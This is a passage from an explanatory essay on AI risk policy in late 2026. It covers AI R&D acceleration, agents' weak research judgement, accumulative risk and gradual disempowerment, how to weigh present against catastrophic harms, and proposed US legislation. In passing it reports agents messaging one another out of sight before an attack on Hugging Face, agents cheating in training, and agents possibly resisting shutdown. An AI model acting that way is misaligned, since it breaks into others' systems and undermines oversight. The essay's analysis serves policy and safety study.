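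The "twice as fast" estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the investigators analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. To keep information from competitors, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

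In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that the public scores may reflect a one-time gain from a new training method, which OpenAI got first and Anthropic later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AIs doing research, since the agents of the time were too weak. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI supports this account of the 2024 speedup, because three of its four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived.

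This explanation fits the public scores well, but METR also saw private data. Its estimate of AI's share covers the months after late 2025, when it agrees that other causes probably mattered more. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

By OpenAI's published count, agents now do 3.1 days of work for every day that a person works in its research organisation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In mid-August the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures measure how much agents work, not how much of that work is useful. A researcher might ask ten agents to try the same idea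 and throw away nine of the results. So the first figure does not mean that OpenAI's research now goes four times as fast, though a company would be unlikely to spend so much on agents that did not help.

### Research that agents still do badly

AI is less impressive when it has to carry out a whole research project by itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have beaten human experts at some narrow tasks that a computer can score, such as making a small language model train faster. But researchers also have to decide which hypotheses to pursue, what evidence would settle a question, and when to give up an approach and start again, and there is no automatic score for those decisions.

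To test this kind of work, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for such a conference. It had six days, $3,000 of AI use, extra money for chips and full access to the web for each one. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers.

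They rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, found little, and presented this as a discovery. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their AI budget unspent.

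Two papers make a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the study, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the result suits their view that AI will change society slowly. But the graders were not on the study team. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it went wrong in much the same ways, though stronger models have appeared since.

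These failures are compatible with the acceleration that METR found. A researcher who no longer has to write code can try more ideas in a week, even if the agents have no good ideas. As long as people must supply the judgement, the number of people with good judgement limits how fast research can go. The present evidence therefore favours a real but moderate speed-up, with AI as a likely cause, over a self-sustaining loop. The evidence would look very different if agents began to show good judgement about research, and Kirgis and colleagues have given others a practical way to check for that.

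### Decisive and accumulative risks

Rapid self-improvement would make a sudden takeover more plausible, since a system could become too capable for its safeguards to contain before anyone had tested them. But people could also lose control without rapid self-improvement. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

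A *decisive* risk leads to catastrophe through one abrupt and overwhelming event, usually the act of a superintelligence, as in the ending of *AI 2027*. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, each of which society could survive alone. These harms interact and weaken society's institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario for 2040 in which manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse. For instance, people who have seen thousands of convincing fakes may not believe a true warning about a cyberattack, and a government they no longer trust will find it harder to organise a response.

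Some invented numbers show why a threshold might exist. Suppose a country can repair 10 units of damage a year and AI causes 8, so the damage never builds up. If some of the damage is to the courts, the press or the civil service, the country may become able to repair only 7 units a year. One unit then goes unrepaired each year. If that further reduces the capacity for repair, the decline speeds up even though AI is doing no more harm than before.

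Harm usually provokes a response. The European Union banned nudification apps within a year of the Grok scandal, and societies have recovered from world wars and pandemics. For Kasirzadeh's argument to work, AI has to damage the ability to respond faster than people can restore it. Deepfakes and cyberattacks might do this, because they affect what people believe and whether their institutions function. A biased hiring system seems less likely to do so, however unfair it is to applicants. Kasirzadeh shows that a catastrophe could build up in this way, but she does not estimate how close any society is to the threshold.

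### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors describe a slower and quieter process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument does not need a disaster, or even an AI that disobeys. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them.
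2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards those who make the substitution. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that does not, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose the means of influencing them. A strike achieves nothing if machines do the work, and a government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.
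5. The losses reinforce one another. Those who control the automated economy can pay for political influence, politics can protect the automated economy, and AI-made culture can persuade people that all of this is normal.
6. Eventually people cannot change course even if most of them want to.

This is what Uuk and colleagues call a passive loss of control. People might end up with no say in their own future even if every system did exactly what its operator asked. This could happen even if the first four premises of the argument that control is already a practical concern, except the one about capability, were false.

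States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of the fourth step. Several tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969, put much of the income into a public fund and remained a democracy. This suggests that citizens can keep their influence even when the state has income that doesn't depend on their work, at least where strong institutions already existed. The comparison is not close, because Norway's government still needed teachers, engineers and police officers, and AI might remove that need too.

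Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant might not prevent all this, although a common objection is that it would. Assistants that understood politics and finance and faithfully served their users' interests might help people defend themselves better than they can today, and would certainly help them notice what was happening. But they would not necessarily give anyone bargaining power, just as an excellent lawyer cannot do much for a client who has nothing the other side wants. People who owned shares in AI companies would be in a stronger position, though they too would depend on courts and police to protect their property.

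Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technology spreads slowly suggests that people will have decades to notice and correct a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and his co-authors see correcting it as the difficulty. A manager who replaces a department with AI benefits immediately, while everyone loses a tiny amount of influence, so decades of sensible decisions could still produce a result that nobody chose. Climate change has long followed this pattern despite ample warning. It also shows that countries can cooperate to some extent when harm is easy to measure, but human influence is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide.

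The argument's main weakness is that it is hard to say what evidence would show it to be wrong. Steady employment, for example, could mean that AI will not replace people or only that it has not done so yet. Kulveit and his co-authors propose tracking how much influence people keep in the economy, culture and politics, which would make part of the argument testable. The second step is the easiest to check but also the least certain, because agents that cannot yet plan a good research paper are a long way from replacing people in almost every role.

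### Where present and distant harms meet

If control can be lost gradually, some of the harms AI causes today may be early stages of that loss. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, for example, people went along with biased AI recommendations. A system like this harms the applicants it rejects. If most reviewers behaved this way, society would also have begun to lose control of who gets work, even though no machine had sought that power. Similarly, job losses hurt workers now and, if they spread far enough, would weaken everyone's bargaining position.

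Gradual changes can also make a sudden event possible. HAL could kill the crew only because people had already given it so much of the ship to run. If a laboratory leaves more of its research to agents each month, then after some years no employee might understand the newest model well enough to see that something is wrong with it, and the resulting failure might take only an afternoon.

Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about present harms with those who worry about existential risk. The two groups do share some work, such as protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks. But remedying a present harm will not always reduce existential risk. For example, a generous pension would make up for much of what a dismissed call centre worker has lost, but the employer would not need people any more than before.

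## What a measured account of near and distant risks includes

Some remedies for present harms do nothing to reduce existential risk, so a government that cares about both has to find measures that help with both, and then divide its remaining money and attention between the two. Since 2019, several researchers have argued that people should plan for the two kinds of risk together instead of leaving each to a separate group.

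### The case for planning for both together

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of the case in a 2019 article. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price quotes one of their reasons, that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that choices people make now can narrow their choices later. For example, if employers accept hiring software that nobody outside the vendor can inspect, they will probably accept its more capable successors on the same terms.

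Price adds that good regulation of AI has to deal with both kinds of risk anyway. He credits Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who wrote about the dispute in 2023, with similar points about dividing resources. Companies already manage risk this way. A chemical manufacturer has to prevent spills this year and also plan for a time when nobody may want its products, and a competent board doesn't call either problem a distraction from the other. It estimates how likely and how bad each one would be, then decides whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, insure against it or give up the activity that causes it.

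Stix and Maas (2021) explain in *Bridging the Gap* that people who disagree about the risks could still agree on what to do. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Such an agreement is suitable when a problem is urgent and the dispute about it is unlikely to be settled soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries adopted without agreeing on where rights come from.

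Stix and Maas also argue that experts have more influence when they cooperate. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to shared policy goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have missed a chance to shape policy. But a few chosen cases cannot establish a general rule, and governments may have paid little attention to nanotechnology for other reasons.

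An alliance of this kind formed in Washington in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, published a letter to the Senate on its website. The signatories include Consumer Reports, which works mainly for consumers, Common Sense Media, which works mainly for children, and the Future of Life Institute (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They left extra protections for children who use chatbots out of their minimum demands and said only that these deserve attention, so groups that join an alliance may find their own cause treated as optional.

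Stix and Maas acknowledge other drawbacks. An agreement can collapse when circumstances change, because its members never agreed on their reasons for supporting it. It can also end a useful argument too early or produce a vague promise of "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. They recommend agreeing on specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

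Several of these authors have worked at Oxford or Cambridge institutes known for studying existential risk. Emily Bender does not regard people who warn of extinction as natural allies, and she could fairly object that the invitation to cooperate comes mostly from them. That would be a reason to examine the terms of any alliance, but a shared audit would protect people no matter who proposed it.

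### Four dimensions instead of two labels

The usual labels make cooperation harder. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe differences on four separate dimensions:

- *Capabilities:* does the concern involve today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts:* will the effects on society come soon or far in the future?
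- *Certainty:* do people understand the problem well, or do they have to speculate?
- *Extremity:* should researchers consider harms of every size, or give priority to the largest?

Each dimension is a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity are more often people's reasons for choosing a subject. People who want solid evidence tend to study bias in present systems, while those trying to prevent the worst outcomes usually have to accept more speculation.

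The labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide these differences. Under one definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone examined, an issue is near-term if society is dealing with it today, and long-term if it arises only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. Cyberattacks could count as both under that definition.

The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and practical it was to work on the problem then.

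When risks are labelled only as near or distant, some subjects are overlooked. Present systems may have effects that last for generations, for instance if biased decisions entrench inequality or if people gradually stop expecting privacy. These are long-term impacts of near-term capabilities, and Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to work mainly in that area because others had neglected it.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become more misleading since 2020. Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the most respected forecast in 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were below ten years, and Häggström proposed abandoning the terms. His argument has since grown stronger, because a danger labelled long-term could arrive before the law against one labelled near-term takes effect. Amodei's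 forecast that a swarm of agents could be capable of hijacking the internet covers March to September 2027, while the European Union's rules for hiring software will not apply until that December.

### Five risks compared

The table compares five risks on the four dimensions, as well as on whether people could undo the harm and how much warning they would get. The entries are rough judgements, especially in the last two rows.

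| Risk | Capabilities needed | Timing of impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Reversibility | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted intrusion | Today's | Now | High that it happens; AI's share is unclear | Usually limited, but severe if it disables hospitals or power | Owners can rebuild systems but cannot recall leaked data | Minutes for one attack, months for a trend |
| Deepfake abuse | Today's | Now, sometimes lasting for years | High | Severe for each victim | Low, because copies keep circulating | Usually none for the victim |
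| Job loss | Today's for some work, better agents for most | Now and over decades | Medium: jobs have gone, but the cause is uncertain | Could affect most workers | Partial: many find new work, often at lower pay | Months or years |
| Engineered pathogens | Disputed, but better AI could give more help | Possibly soon | Low | Up to a global catastrophe | Outbreaks end, but the dead do not return | Perhaps none before the first cases |
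| Loss of control | Beyond today's agents for lasting loss | Months to decades away, if ever | Low | Up to extinction | Little or none in the extreme case | Hours if sudden, years if gradual |

An engineered pathogen is a germ that someone has altered, for example to spread more easily. Amodei lists bioterrorism among AI's serious risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and economic disruption. Sharp argues that biological weapons are hard to make in practice, which is a reason for low certainty about the risk. It fits neither camp well, because it would come from ordinary human malice but could approach the scale of a takeover.

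When to act depends partly on how much warning a harm gives and whether it can be reversed. A government can respond to job losses as they occur, with benefits and retraining, because they develop over months and people can often find other work. It has to prevent deepfake abuse, because victims get no warning and nobody can reliably delete every copy. Deepfakes resemble engineered pathogens in this respect, although the two differ enormously in scale. Waiting for conclusive evidence of harm would therefore suit job losses much better than deepfakes or pathogens.

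### A ranking with invented numbers

Describing risks carefully still does not settle how much to spend on each. Suppose that a present harm kills 100,000 people a year for ten years, or 1 million in all. Over the same ten years there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000,

which is 80 times as many as the present harm will cause.

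Now suppose that two programmes cost the same. One would halve the present harm. The other would cut the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of itself, from 1% to 0.99%. Their benefits are

0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 lives

and

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation.

The catastrophe programme comes first, but its lead is much smaller than the 80-fold difference in size between the problems, because the ranking also depends on how much of each problem the money removes. The two programmes are equal if the chance of catastrophe is 0.625%. At 0.5%, the catastrophe programme saves 400,000 lives in expectation and comes second.

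A funder can often pay for more than one programme. Suppose a second programme of each kind achieves half as much as the first, because the easiest work is already done. The table gives the expected number of lives saved.

| Programme | Catastrophe has a 0.5% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the present harm | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Second on the present harm | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
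| First on the catastrophe | 400,000 | 800,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Second on the catastrophe | 200,000 | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |

With money for two programmes, the best choice is one that addresses catastrophe and one that addresses present problems, whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% or 1%. People who disagree about the probability by a factor of two could therefore agree on the budget. Large disagreements still matter a great deal, because at 10% both catastrophe programmes do far more good than either of the others, and Hubinger's estimate is above roughly this level.

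### Objections to the ranking

Loi and colleagues would object that nobody knows whether the chance is 0.5%, 1% or something else. Price replies that people often have to act on rough estimates, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*. Months before its January 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail disastrously. The day before the launch, they advised a delay because of the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

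NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Neither group had large statistical trials. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement was far closer to the actual rate than the managers' figure.

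The comparison shows that expert judgement can be useful without good statistics, but the engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and as Price acknowledges, AI researchers have a less direct link to the danger they describe. The size of the improvement is also harder to estimate than the probability. A research programme might cut the risk by a tenth, leave it unchanged, or increase it by helping companies build more capable systems. Ng's old objection that he did not know how to work on the problem productively is about this number. Calculations like these can identify large differences, but they should not be used to choose between programmes with similar estimates.

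Price thinks the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency department treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is dangerous. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI, Price favours the hospital's approach, which he summarises as "big bang, low bar".

Price's principle is persuasive for precautions that take little effort, such as reporting incidents. A long ban on AI research would have serious drawbacks if the danger proved imaginary, including any delay to medical treatments. The evidence needed to justify a remedy should therefore rise with the remedy's drawbacks as well as fall with the size of the danger. People can use Price's principle to decide when to take a risk seriously without accepting every proposal for reducing it.

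Pascal's wager also has a finite version, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can always increase the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The invented example also limits the problem by counting only 8 billion people. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, cutting it by a hundredth would save

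0.000000001 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.08 lives.

The present harm would then easily outweigh the distant risk. Reversing that result would require counting about 50 quadrillion lives, which is possible only by including an immense future population.

Fairness is the hardest objection to answer with arithmetic. The programme that addresses the present harm saves 500,000 people. The catastrophe programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 8 billion people and otherwise makes no difference. Some people will reasonably prefer the programme that is certain to save lives.

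The programmes also distribute their benefits differently. Suppose the present harm threatens 10 million people, of whom one in ten will die. Halving the deaths lowers each person's risk from 10% to 5%. The catastrophe programme lowers everyone's risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is 500 times less per person. Someone who thinks the people in most danger have the strongest claim to help may choose the first programme even though the second saves more lives in expectation.

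Prunkl and Whittlestone note that people's moral beliefs can determine their priorities, however certain or extreme they think the risks are. A person who gives priority to the worst off will probably work on social justice. A person who thinks we owe more to people alive today than to future generations has a reason to focus on present harms. That reason is weaker if an AI catastrophe could come within ten years, because it would kill people who are alive today.

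Some duties do not belong in a ranking of risks. A company whose chatbot edits photographs to make people appear naked owes those people a remedy because it helped cause the harm, even if the money would save more lives in alignment research. Rankings are useful to governments and foundations with money to allocate, after everyone has met such obligations.

### Measures that help with both

Incident reporting, outside audits, evaluators inside AI companies and better security would reduce some present harms and also make a later loss of control less likely. Each helps much more with some present harms than with others.

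Incident reports can warn others before a small failure becomes a large one. OpenAI noticed its agents leaving messages for one another weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had reported this to a regulator, other companies could have looked for the same behaviour, and an investigation might have prevented the attack. Researchers would also have gained early evidence of how agents cooperate.

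The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, included incident reporting and independent audits. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements would vary with the developer's size and focus on the most advanced models. Such a system would probably record the attack on Hugging Face, but it might miss a small company's nudification app or a hiring program that rejects older applicants. Incident reporting therefore helps address both near and distant risks only if the law defines an incident broadly enough.

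On 3 December 2026, the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

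According to the statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes the failure at Hugging Face quite well. Auditors who checked for such access would both protect other companies from break-ins and test whether developers can restrain their agents.

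However, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The audits will be much more useful if the auditors publish what they examined, what they found and what the company refused to show them.

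Security is probably the best example of a measure that helps with both near and distant risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that people had exposed by accident, and a human criminal could have used them too. Better security protects customers' data, makes it harder for thieves to copy a powerful model and gives a misbehaving agent fewer ways to escape.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and during the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Some of the issues may have been trivial, so the number alone is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a leading laboratory had a lot of ordinary security work left to do.

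Evaluators inside a company can see problems that a test of the finished product would miss, such as agents cheating during training. They could also check whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations with distressed users, but whether they do depends on their instructions. A team that a company invites to study loss of control may lack both the expertise and the authority to investigate harm to children.

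### What Congress and Amodei propose

Three bills before Congress would make parts of this compulsory. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
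| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release of advanced models | The government can block dangerous ones | Developers need approval first | The Commerce Secretary can block dangerous ones |
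| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | The regulator could require them |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest: it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had a much simpler claim against OpenAI. Such liability compensates a present victim and gives developers a financial reason to control their agents.

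Government evaluators would partly address Karpf's objections to voluntary ones, though the law would also need rules about evaluators later taking jobs at companies they evaluated.

The draft's greatest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, these measures would start in July 2028, long after the period in Amodei's forecast.

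Amodei made his own proposals for legislation at the end of November, based on five principles. The technology writer Michael Parekh summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, with disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training.
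3. Embedded evaluators, as in Amodei's September plan.
4. A waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds that block training or use of a model unless safety and security have kept pace.

These are stricter than the legislation Anthropic seemed to want a month earlier. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Lawmakers will learn more about the company's position from the bill it supports in negotiations than from either document.

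Anthropic has begun to apply the fourth principle to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. For example, if a company produced such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8% of that time and a 90-day wait about half. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so even 90 days would not halve the speed of progress.

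### Where the two compete

Rules that apply only to the most advanced models, such as a waiting period, do not help someone whose photograph is already in a nudification app. Much present harm comes from cheap open models and from ordinary software such as hiring systems. A legislature that addressed only frontier AI would neglect most of the people AI harms now.

Political bargaining could make this worse. Federal laws can override state laws, and technology companies often want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about advanced AI but thinks federal law could reasonably override states on matters such as deepfakes and child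 safety.

A single strong national law on deepfakes might serve victims better than differing state laws. But negotiators who cared mostly about extinction could give up good state laws on present harms to win votes for stricter control of frontier models. The three bills avoid this for now because none would override stronger state laws.

Precautions can also interfere with one another. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking stopped its models from doing much of the analysis that Hugging Face needed after the attack. Loosening them for everyone would have helped criminals too. Giving defenders faster access would reduce the conflict, though someone would have to verify their identities.

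Money and staff are less fixed than the argument about distraction often assumes. Häggström points out that attention to one field can make people take a wider subject more seriously, and some of the new interest may spread to the neighbouring field. Companies can also draw safety staff from the effort to build more powerful AI instead of from the study of present harms. According to Parekh, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Some resources remain scarce, including the time of legislators and of auditors who understand both discrimination law and AI agents.

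### Observations that should change priorities

A division of effort that makes sense in December 2026 may be wrong a year later. Funders and governments should decide in advance what evidence would lead them to change it, because people who wait can usually fit new events to their old opinion.

Three observations would justify moving effort towards the risk of losing control of AI. The first is agents resisting a person who tries to switch them off, outside a staged test, when they have a good chance of completing their task. The second is agents continuing to operate for days while a team tries to remove them. Neither happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The third is agents planning and judging open-ended research well enough for leading conferences to accept their papers, because AI progress might then depend much less on people.

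Other results would support moving effort towards present harms. Outside evaluators might find, over several generations of models, that good behaviour in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Incidents might become rarer even as companies ran more agents. OpenAI's pretraining loss might stop falling so quickly, as gw's explanation predicts. Better evidence about present harms would matter as much. If researchers could show that a particular chatbot design increased suicides, or that AI caused most of the rise in data breaches, governments would have a clear target and a way to measure success.

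A year without a disaster should change people's minds only a little. Suppose that someone is undecided between a worried view, on which there is a 30% chance of a major loss-of-control incident by the end of September 2027, and a sceptical view that puts the chance at 5%. If nothing happens, the probability that the worried view is right falls from 50% to

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%.

If a major incident does happen, it rises to

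0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

Both figures are invented, but the difference between them is typical of rare events. Smaller incidents and near misses are more common, so regulators can learn from them sooner if companies have to report them.

One useful measure of gradual loss of control would be how often people overrule the systems that advise them. An employer could insert a few bad recommendations into its hiring software, count how many its reviewers caught, and correct the rest before they affected any applicant. A falling rate would be a reason to restore human judgement in that office, and the same test would help protect job applicants.
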